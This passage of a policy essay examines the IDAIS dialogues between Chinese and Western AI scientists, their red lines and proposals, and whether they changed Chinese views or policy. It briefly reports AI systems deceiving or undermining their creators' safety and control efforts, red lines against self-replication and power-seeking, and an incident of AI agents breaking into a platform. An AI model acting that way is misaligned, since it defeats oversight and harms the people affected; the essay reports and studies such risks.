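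The Beijing group drew the lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people have expressly approved it and helped.
- No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No AI system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
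- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The other lines depend on the last one. For example, a regulator has to test a system to find out whether it could help build a weapon, and the test is worthless if the system can hide that ability.

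These lines are much more definite than the Asilomar Principles, but people could easily disagree about what "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" mean. The lines also mix behaviour with ability. A system crosses the line on power only by acting, but it crosses the line on cyberattacks as soon as it could carry one out, even if it never does. The signatories knew the list needed work and called for methods to make it testable before there was a real risk of a system crossing a line.

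To enforce the lines, they proposed that countries let a developer sell in their markets only if an international audit found that its home country's rules met a global standard. They put the burden of proof on developers and repeated the demand for a third of research budgets.

Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying signed for the first time in Beijing, as did Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed for the first time there, so two senior people at Chinese AI companies had publicly accepted limits on what their companies could build. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who took part, spoke of remarkable agreement. Ord had signed too, and people who like the result of a meeting are the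 most likely to feel that it reached agreement.

### Emergency agreements and proof of safety

The Venice meeting, from 5 to 8 September 2024, was about enforcement. In the New York Times report, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, imagined that someone had detected models starting to improve themselves and asked, "Who are you going to call?" IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed that each country set up an authority to register advanced models and respond to incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on contingency plans and "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response.

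The group also described how a developer should show that a model is safe. Regulators would first set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and a government could require outside experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if someone used it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

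The third proposal was for research on verification. If China and the United States both promised not to train a certain kind of model, each would want to check that the other was keeping its promise, but neither would want inspectors copying its trade secrets. The signatories suggested audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They also asked states to treat safety research as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over what AI can do.

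Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice statement. Futurism complained that it offered many remedies but was vague about the risks and how they might arise. That criticism is fair if the statement is read alone, but the signatories referred readers to the Beijing red lines for the specific dangers.

The text exists in two versions. In the one printed by Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute and edits its magazine, new funds for independent safety research should eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. The version in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, has "a significant fraction" instead. AGORA's version is vaguer on funding but stricter on safety. It demands a quantitative safety case, while Gardels's asks developers to show, in a way that people can follow, that the probability of harm is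 low. Gardels may have received an early draft. If so, someone late in the process removed the proposal's only number, the "one third" that the group had asked for twice before.

### Deception in existing systems

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, ending the day before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. It focused on deception by AI systems and the danger that future systems might escape human control. The signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts", and described several examples.

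Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that much of the statement repeated earlier ones, but that those had described the risks as mostly in the future. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement, but the difference is clear from the texts themselves. In Beijing the group had said that no AI systems should be able to consistently mislead their makers, and sixteen months later it reported that some systems sometimes tried to mislead them. "Capability" and "propensity" need different evidence, because a laboratory test can prove that a model is able to deceive without showing how often it would do so in ordinary use.

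The demands changed less than the description of the problem. Developers were still expected to prove that their systems were safe through testing, deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. States were still expected to agree on red lines that each could verify. The new demand was for investment in "safe-by-design" AI, meaning systems built to be safe from the start, without relying on protections added later.

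The new signatories included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in the United States and advises Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Attacks by criminals and terrorists

From 17 to 19 April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London to discuss a different subject, how to stop people from using AI to attack whole societies. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, published the full text of the group's statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year people with very little capacity of their own would be able to launch some kinds of cyberattack that only states could manage until then. They thought some damage was already likely.

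They wanted governments to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and build their own capacity to test what AI models can do in an attack. They also wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability above which a company must test a model before release and, if necessary, delay it. They called for a "legal compact" to back this up, since they thought voluntary promises would not be enough. They said developers should give trusted defenders early access, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them, and should check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models.

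In the half on biology, the signatories wrote that in two years AI systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. They asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that a supplier would notice if a customer ordered part of a dangerous virus. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, they recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, because safeguards added afterwards are easy to remove. They also proposed graded oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which descend from the containment levels that biologists agreed at Asilomar in 1975.

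The London statement mentions loss of human control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead. It never uses the phrase "red line." The signatories wrote that some AI systems could already carry out offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. This is close to the ability the Beijing group had wanted to forbid, but the London group did not discuss whether any system had crossed that line.

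The statement's official Chinese translation does not quite match the English. In the English version, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. That looks like carelessness, but a difference in the footnote defining "non-state actors" matters more. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese covers actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks a foreign power grid on a government's orders could therefore count as a non-state actor under the English definition but not under the Chinese one.

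### Where agreement is easiest

Criminals and terrorists are a convenient common enemy, because if a gang shuts down hospitals in Shanghai or Chicago, neither government has to admit that its own laboratories or armed forces were the problem. Much of the remedy also builds on rules that countries already have, such as those on ordering synthetic DNA. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12* suggested in March 2024 that biosecurity could be a fruitful area for cooperation because the threat crosses borders. Yao, Zeng Yi and Tse have all signed a separate text, the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI* from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It makes the same argument as the London statement, that AI both lowers the barriers to causing harm and increases how much harm is possible.

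Earlier meetings had raised the London subject. In 2023 the Ditchley group warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and two of the five Beijing lines covered weapons and cyberattacks. But the Beijing lines applied to every AI system, whoever ran it, so a state that used AI to attack a rival's banks would have crossed the line on cyberattacks just as a gang would. The London statement is about non-state actors. It leaves out governments' use of AI to attack each other, the subject on which Chinese and American scientists would find it hardest to agree and their governments would be least likely to listen.

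Events at the time may explain the change just as well. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, ten days before the meeting, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. In the same month, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. AI scientists meeting that April would probably have wanted to talk about cyberattacks even if they had all come from the same country. Both explanations are probably partly true, and we can't separate them on the basis of one statement.

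FLI won broad support in 2017 by keeping its wording loose. The London group instead narrowed its subject and made more specific demands, including a law that would let governments delay the release of a model. That is a lot to ask of an industry, but scientists who disagreed about how likely AI is to escape human control could still support it as a defence against hackers.

Another way to make agreement easier is to ask only for research. Singapore's government did this in 2025 with a conference that produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta sent people, and the participants came from 11 countries, including the United States and China, according to Euronews (2025). The document covers how to assess the risks of AI systems, build trustworthy ones and control them, and it includes a section on assessing the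 risk of losing control. But it is a list of research topics, much like FLI's in 2015. A company can support more research on loss of control without delaying any product, whereas an IDAIS statement would require it to prove its models safe before release.

### Who signed and who was there

Hinton signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and the organisers say he was one of the scientists who worked on it there. But Concordia AI believes that his trip to Shanghai in July 2025 was his first visit to China. If so, he either joined the Beijing meeting by video or signed the statement without attending. He took part in the Venice meeting remotely, and Bengio did the same in Shanghai, according to Gu Yu (2025) in the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Scientists who join by video can help draft a text, but they miss the dinners and walks.

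Others attended but did not sign. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent participants in Shanghai. He is not on the list of signatories, although his laboratory was a host and two of its researchers signed. Kai-Fu Lee met the group in Beijing and did not sign either. This does not prove that either man disagreed. Lee came on the second day, when the statement was finished, and the head of a large laboratory may need permission that a junior researcher does not.

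The table below uses IDAIS's lists but adds Zhang Ya-Qin and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to the signatories of the Venice statement, raising the total from 31 to 33. FAR.AI's page marks both as signatories, and the group photograph shows that Zhang was in Venice. The London signatories can't be counted, although all four founders signed.

| Meeting | Signatories | Working or living in China | Had signed an earlier statement |
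|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 19 | 4 | – |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Venice, 2024 | 33 | 12 | 18 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 21 |

Fifty-eight people signed at least one of these four statements, and 28 signed more than one. Seven signed all four: the four founders, Heide, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Hadfield. Hadfield is the only one of the seven who neither founded the dialogues nor worked for the organisations that ran them.

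At the Shanghai meeting, two thirds of the signatories had already signed an earlier statement. Organisers of a long dialogue want people to come back, because trust between Chinese and American scientists takes years to build. But Russell's fourth signature is not new evidence of what mainstream scientists think, and adding up the number of signatories from each meeting counts him four times.

Few signatories work at the companies with the most advanced models. Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but nobody on the four lists names OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta as an employer. Li Hang of ByteDance signed in Beijing but not again, perhaps only because nobody invited him.

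Most of the first-time signatories come from China. Nine of the 13 in Beijing worked or lived in China, as did eight of the 11 in Shanghai. Organisers who meet in a Chinese city will naturally invite more people who live nearby, and only four of the 15 first-time signatories in Venice came from China.

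## Whether the dialogues changed Chinese scientists' views or policy

Many new signatories came from China, so China is a sensible place to look for changed minds. IDAIS has published no survey of its participants, but their speeches and papers can show whether they were already warning of catastrophe before they attended a dialogue. If they were, the dialogue can't have been what first made them worry.

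### Five Chinese participants before and after

In May 2023, five months before Ditchley, more than 370 experts and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety says it organised the *Statement on AI Risk* to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, much as Alexander thought FLI had done at Asilomar. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) lists Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua among the first signatories. Zhang and Zeng also signed the first IDAIS statement that October, but they had already endorsed this concern before the dialogue took place.

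| Participant | Before the first dialogue | Among the first to sign in May 2023 | First IDAIS signature | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Raised AI safety in talks from about 2020; co-wrote a paper on extreme risks | No | October 2023 | Warned of deception and existential risk in 2025 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Spoke publicly about AI safety in early 2023 | Yes | October 2023 | Advised on an international scientific report on AI safety in 2024 |
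| Zeng Yi | Warned the UN Security Council of extinction in July 2023 | Yes | October 2023 | Spoke on existential risk at a US senator's event in 2026 |
| Xue Lan | Chaired the committee behind 2021 norms on human control; co-wrote the same paper as Yao | No | March 2024 | Spoke at the same event as Zeng |
| Zhang HongJiang | Chaired an academy that held a forum on AI safety in June 2023 | No | October 2023 | – |

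Yao matters most, because both academics and officials listen to him. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. In October 2023, shortly before the Ditchley meeting, he and Xue co-wrote a paper with Bengio and Hinton warning that unchecked AI could lead to mass death and even human extinction. They also wanted big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Ditchley group asked for the same share in the first IDAIS statement, so two of the Chinese scientists who would sign IDAIS texts had supported the statement's most memorable number before the meeting.

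There is less evidence about Zhang HongJiang. Sheehan reports that the Beijing Academy of AI, which Zhang chaired, brought prominent Chinese and Western computer scientists together for a full day on AI safety that June. Zhang had clearly encountered the arguments before Ditchley, though the forum doesn't show that he shared the speakers' fears.

This seems to result from who attended the dialogues rather than what happened at them. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped found the dialogues, presumably because they were already concerned.

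The dialogues could still have made these scientists more worried or more outspoken. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yao warning in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". In 2026, Xue and Zeng spoke alongside Tegmark at an event on existential risk chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG. But Yao's remarks had become more frequent and more urgent during 2023, and Zeng told the Security Council about the risk of extinction three months before Ditchley. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is an obvious cause. Sheehan describes a rapid rise in Chinese discussion of AI safety in the following months, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI dates the rise to about the same time in the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*.

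Some Chinese scientists had thought about the problem long before that. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites a 2015 article by Huang Tiejun of Peking University about a "superbrain" that might surpass people. Huang was hopeful, but wrote that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. In 2021 he and Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has briefed China's top leaders on AI, helped write a paper on an intelligence explosion. They expected catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua told a conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Zhou Bowen, who took part in the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, had argued a year earlier that research urgently needed to shift towards safety.

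The most promising case for an effect of IDAIS is Zhipu AI. Its head, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Two months later, at a government summit in Seoul, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign a set of international safety commitments. The timing is consistent with an effect, and a promise by a company is a bigger step than another speech by a professor. However, Li Hang of ByteDance had also signed the Beijing red lines, and ByteDance did not sign the Seoul commitments. Zhipu may have had other reasons for signing, such as wanting foreign customers or a place among the leading laboratories.

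### What observers of China conclude

Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued in 2024 that Chinese views of AI safety had shifted significantly in two years. He drew on research papers, public statements and government documents. He treats the first two IDAIS meetings and the British and South Korean summits as signs of that shift, but does not try to measure the meetings' separate effect. He also explains that a few professors can matter because academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, while company bosses have less say in policy than American ones do. If a dialogue did change what Yao or Xue thought, the government would have a good chance of hearing about it.

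Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a 2026 Concordia AI report cited in a Jewish World Review column. This is good evidence that they are doing more safety work, which is harder to fake than concern. It is weaker evidence that their views changed, since they may be following fashion or funding, and AI research as a whole was probably growing too. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, also describes a study in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

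The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that studies technological rivalry with China, gives a less hopeful account. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that Americans debate safety versus speed, while the main Chinese debate is over control versus speed. The Communist Party wants companies and local governments to adopt AI quickly, but it fears losing control of information and social order. Lee's main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. Chen worried, for example, that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest, but he did not propose slowing development.

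Lee does find a community in China that worries about losing control of AI, including at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but she thinks this community has far less institutional power than the ministries responsible for security and industry. She adds that Chinese companies usually worry more that a model will produce politically sensitive content and get them into trouble with regulators.

Sheehan and Lee disagree less than their titles suggest, because Sheehan mostly followed scientists and the language of official texts, while Lee asked which ministries have power. Concern can spread among professors while the security ministry still worries about fake videos. Translation makes the question harder because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A foreign reader who sees it in a government plan may think of runaway superintelligence when the officials who wrote the plan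 meant censorship or hacking. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ in fundamental ways, disputing Western researchers who see them converging.

### Chinese policy since 2023

Some Chinese policies followed closely after a dialogue, but at least one used official language that predated IDAIS by two years. In October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting, President Xi Jinping introduced a plan for global AI governance that called for AI to remain under human control. Sheehan finds almost the same words in ethical norms from September 2021. Xue chaired the committee of experts that wrote those norms and advised the science ministry.

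In July 2024, four months after IDAIS participants met officials in Beijing, Party leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. They did so at the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. Sheehan thinks the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, because the clause follows others on food, medicines and biosecurity. The Beijing dialogue might have contributed to the decision, but officials had other reasons to act, including ChatGPT and China's participation in the British summit. They could also hear from Yao and Xue without foreigners present.

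The closest link between IDAIS and a Chinese institution is that Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, who had all signed IDAIS statements, are among the leading figures of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Xue introduced CnAISDA in February 2025, on the sidelines of a summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and Yao gave a speech, according to another issue of Concordia's AI Safety in China. CnAISDA is much weaker than the national authorities that the Venice group had proposed five months earlier. It is a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and advises the government at home.

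*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Its summary credits international events with making AI safety a legitimate concern in China, and names the 2023 British summit and the Center for AI Safety's statement. It doesn't name IDAIS, though the three researchers had reason to notice it. Oliver Guest had co-written the guide for organisers of such dialogues, and the study was published by Carnegie, whose president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is listed among the Venice signatories in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The two events were only examples, so IDAIS may also have helped make the concern legitimate, by giving Chinese scientists a place among famous foreign colleagues. The researchers think the government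 probably backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted China to take part in global discussions.

Later policy offers mixed evidence that the dialogues had an effect. In September 2025, standards bodies under China's internet regulator released a safety framework that covers the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Longterm Wiki. Lee says the regulator's latest framework recognises loss of control and biological risks. But *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led test for data leaks and false answers, which are ordinary product faults.

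The strongest official language came in November 2026, when the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could give AI goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan considered this the strongest statement on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, but cautions that it may be the journal's own view and did not call for a slowdown. Gao and Huang had used the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2021. Chinese readers can also encounter the idea without any dialogue. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that an influential account on the Chinese app WeChat summarised a long essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a day after it came out.

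No official or government document seems to have credited IDAIS with any of these steps. This is weaker evidence against its influence than it sounds, since private dialogues are useful to governments partly because nobody has to acknowledge them. Chinese officials also have a particular reason not to credit IDAIS. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. An official who agreed with an IDAIS proposal would therefore do better to present it as a Chinese idea.

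The dialogues may also have carried ideas from China to the West, which people who look only for Western influence on China could miss. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers published a report on AI safety as "global public goods". The Venice group used nearly the same phrase as the title of its statement in September. The idea may have travelled from Shanghai to Venice, or both groups may have taken it from economists, who have long used the term.

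### The US–China agreement of September 2026

The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) traces the meeting to talks between Xi and President Joe Biden the previous November. It ended without a joint statement, and President Donald Trump and Xi did not agree to restart the dialogue until May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. After Xi's visit to Washington that September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither side agreed to slow AI development.

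Parts of this resemble the emergency arrangements in the Venice statement. In April 2026 the London group, worried about criminals and terrorists, said the United States and China had a special responsibility to coordinate. A month later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new talks would help keep non-state actors from getting AI models. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reprints his remarks.

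But the London group and Bessent were probably reacting to the same thing. Geopolitechs links the renewed talks to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed people just before the London meeting. Then in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, cite that attack as one reason calls for common standards had become more urgent. A government that has just seen such an attack doesn't need scientists to suggest an emergency line. The idea is also old, and existing lines have not always worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

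The officials in charge also had little apparent connection to IDAIS. Bessent announced the American proposal for an alert system after meeting He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles economic policy. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI talks took place within trade consultations. Lim and Kok do not mention IDAIS, and neither do the Tsinghua scholars in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, saw signs that the two countries were converging on AI safety, but pointed to the heads of AI laboratories rather than IDAIS. IDAIS might have prepared some advisers for the agreement, but the only public evidence for that is a resemblance between texts.

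### What participants are free to say

Sceptics can reply that the Chinese statements reveal little, because scientists there say what their government permits. The blogger behind Logogram partly agrees. Prominent Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and some may repeat a message they have been ordered to promote. But they have considerable freedom until the leadership settles on a position, so outsiders can learn something from the subjects they choose. Most of the speeches Logogram cites were given in Chinese to audiences in China, so it is unlikely that they were meant to fool foreigners. The blogger finds it more plausible that some experts want to look like farsighted members of an international elite, and an invitation to meet Bengio and Hinton could well strengthen that wish.

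Huang's later remarks are hard to interpret. He signed FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause, but in 2025 he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. That view suited a government determined to catch up with the United States, but it is also a respectable one that many Western researchers hold, and Huang never withdrew his support for the pause. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, attributes the quietness of the Chinese debate to control rather than consent. If she is right, outsiders can't tell from a Chinese scientist's silence whether that scientist is worried.

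Another reason for doubt is that the same names recur. Some of the people who regularly attend IDAIS also lead CnAISDA and speak at foreign events about extinction, so Yao's paper, his IDAIS signatures and his role in CnAISDA are not separate signs of Chinese concern. A small group can still be influential if officials listen to it, and some of this group have advised the government for years, but they had that access before IDAIS began.

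Beijing's reaction to Amodei is the fact hardest to reconcile with the view that the dialogues changed policy. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. Two days later China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, names the spokesman as Guo Jiakun and argues that Beijing wants an equal part in setting standards.

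In the same essay, Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger. A Chinese official could believe everything he wrote about runaway AI and still reject that plan. IDAIS had also never asked for a general slowdown; its signatories wanted developers to prove that particular systems were safe. So the rebuke doesn't show that officials dismiss catastrophic risk, but it does show that five dialogues had not persuaded Beijing to treat a warning from a leading American laboratory more as a shared problem than as a threat to China.

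### The case for contact

People can defend such talks without claiming that they changed anyone's mind. R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years in a different track 2 dialogue between the two countries, argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that mutual interest keeps such talks going even without trust, and that they let people try out ideas before governments commit themselves. Tsinghua CISS discussed the importance of shared terminology in a podcast on the talks. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so two delegations could sign a promise to cooperate on AI safety and go home with different ideas of what they had promised.

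Sheehan also argues, in a passage that Jewish World Review quotes, that without some view of the other side's safety work, leaders will "understandably assume the worst" and suspect their rival of sacrificing safety to win. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest but vital. Scientists who meet every year are well placed to tell their governments what the other country's laboratories are doing about safety.

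This defence is plausible, but it holds IDAIS to a lower standard than its organisers did in 2023, when they also wanted to inform talks between governments. It is also hard to test, because almost any friendly meeting produces contact. IDAIS is one of a growing number of such dialogues, and Edelman's began about four years earlier.

The best evidence for the value of contact between scientists is that it continued while the US and Chinese governments held no direct talks on AI safety, from the Geneva meeting in May 2024 until Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In those two years, Chinese and Western scientists met through IDAIS in Venice, Shanghai and London, and signed a joint text each time. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier official efforts had turned into exchanges of grievances or had broken down over unrelated disputes.

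## What participants of 2015 and 2017 said before and after

Several of the Chinese scientists in IDAIS had already warned of catastrophe before they attended a dialogue. FLI's first two meetings are a better test of whether a meeting can change minds, because some well-known guests had publicly dismissed the danger beforehand and kept commenting on it afterwards.

### Two reports of a change in the room

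Nate Soares of MIRI went to the January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Six months later, he wrote on MIRI's website that he had instead found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them. He called the meeting a turning point. By his count, fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. He expected that some people would one day see Puerto Rico as the birthplace of the field.

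The consensus Soares described is milder than the claim he had expected to defend. A guest who thought superintelligence was two centuries away could still agree that many challenges lay ahead. Soares was also writing for MIRI's donors the day before a fundraiser, and he thanked them for helping to bring this moment about. His report that Selman and Russell had just become research advisers to MIRI is harder to attribute to enthusiasm, because a senior professor takes a small risk by lending his name to an organisation on the fringe of his field. But both men had helped organise the meeting, so they are poor examples of people it won over.

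In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), Selman had the impression that guests agreed much more at Asilomar than in Puerto Rico, and he called two years of progress "very dramatic". The agreement he meant was that AI safety matters and that researchers and companies are responsible for it. He also said there was no consensus on when superhuman AI might emerge, and that AI scientists might differ over how big the catastrophic risk was. He had helped to organise both meetings and had good reason to see progress between them.

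Soares and Selman both described the general mood of a meeting, and neither named anyone who arrived doubtful and left worried. The mood can also change from one meeting to the next because different people attend, which is called a selection effect. Suppose 50 of 80 guests at a first meeting think AI safety is important. If 40 of those 50 return for the second meeting but only 10 of the other 30 do, 80 per cent of the returning guests think it is important, up from 63 per cent at the first meeting, although nobody has changed their mind.

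Most of FLI's guests at Asilomar were new, and some who had been in Puerto Rico did not come back. One was Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who wrote in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that he could have argued for a strong principle on transparency if FLI had invited him. The newcomers included LeCun, Ng and Etzioni, who should have made the second group more sceptical. The turnover could have exaggerated a real change in opinion or hidden part of it. Following the same people over time avoids this problem.

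### Eight participants

The table covers eight prominent AI researchers who attended at least one of the two meetings. The last column describes any change in view using four categories: private belief, willingness to speak, beliefs about colleagues, and work. A dash does not mean the person said nothing.

| Participant | Before | Attended | Within two years | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
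| Yoshua Bengio | 2016: doubted that AI would run out of control by improving itself | 2017 | 2018: not concerned about superintelligence | 2026: chairs an international report on AI risks | Beliefs about colleagues in 2017; private belief, speech and work in 2023 |
| Yann LeCun | 2016: thought advanced AI was far off | 2017 | 2017: agreed to the Asilomar Principles | 2026: doubted that language models lead to human-level AI | None clear |
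| Andrew Ng | 2015: compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars | 2017 | – | 2023: accused large companies of stoking fear of extinction | None clear |
| Oren Etzioni | 2016: denied that experts saw superintelligence as a threat | 2017 | 2017: called Musk's fears alarmist | – | None clear |
| Bart Selman | 2009: co-wrote the AAAI panel's sceptical report | 2015, 2017 | 2017: "quite certain" the risk was not zero | – | Private belief, probably before 2015; work |
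| Thomas Dietterich | – | 2015, 2017 | 2015: doubted an intelligence explosion but backed research on control | – | Work |
| Francesca Rossi | – | 2015, 2017 | 2017: called value alignment the principle closest to her heart | – | Work |
| Richard Sutton | – | 2015, 2017 | – | 2025: expected AI to succeed humanity | None clear |

Bengio was the only participant who went from publicly doubting superintelligence to devoting his career to the danger, and he did so six years after the meeting he attended.

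### Yoshua Bengio

In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview from January 2016, before Asilomar, Knight (2016) asked Bengio whether an AI might start improving itself and become difficult to control. Bengio replied that nobody built AI that way, and that machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and improved only in very specialised ways. He was more worried about lost jobs and about people misusing AI for war or manipulative advertising. But he answered "Absolutely" when Knight asked whether researchers should still think about the long-term consequences.

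Readers interpreted this differently. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, V_V (2016) counted Bengio among the public sceptics, with Ng and LeCun. A commenter called Vika objected that the three were sceptical in different ways. According to Vika, Ng thought human-level AI was ridiculously far away and that predictions beyond five years were useless, while LeCun and Bengio thought it was far from imminent but approved of people working on long-term safety.

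David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, added that he had discussed the subject with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue, as have Yann and Andrew". Another reader's reply dates the comment to 2016, so the change he described came before any of the three went to Asilomar. Krueger did not say how much their views had changed. He wanted AI researchers to take the risk more seriously and may have been quick to see signs that they were, but he knew Bengio personally and was still pessimistic about how fast attitudes were changing. If he was right, the three men's opinions were already shifting when FLI invited them.

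At Asilomar, Bengio gave one of the opening talks, and the next day he sat on the panel about human-level AI with LeCun and Etzioni. *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017) was published eleven days after the conference ended. In it, Bengio said that the discussions of safe AI had "left a strong impression" and given him ideas, and that he found Russell's technical proposals inspiring. When Conn suggested that he had not been thinking about AI safety quite as much before the conference, Bengio answered "True." He added that the conference had helped him understand a community he had not really known.

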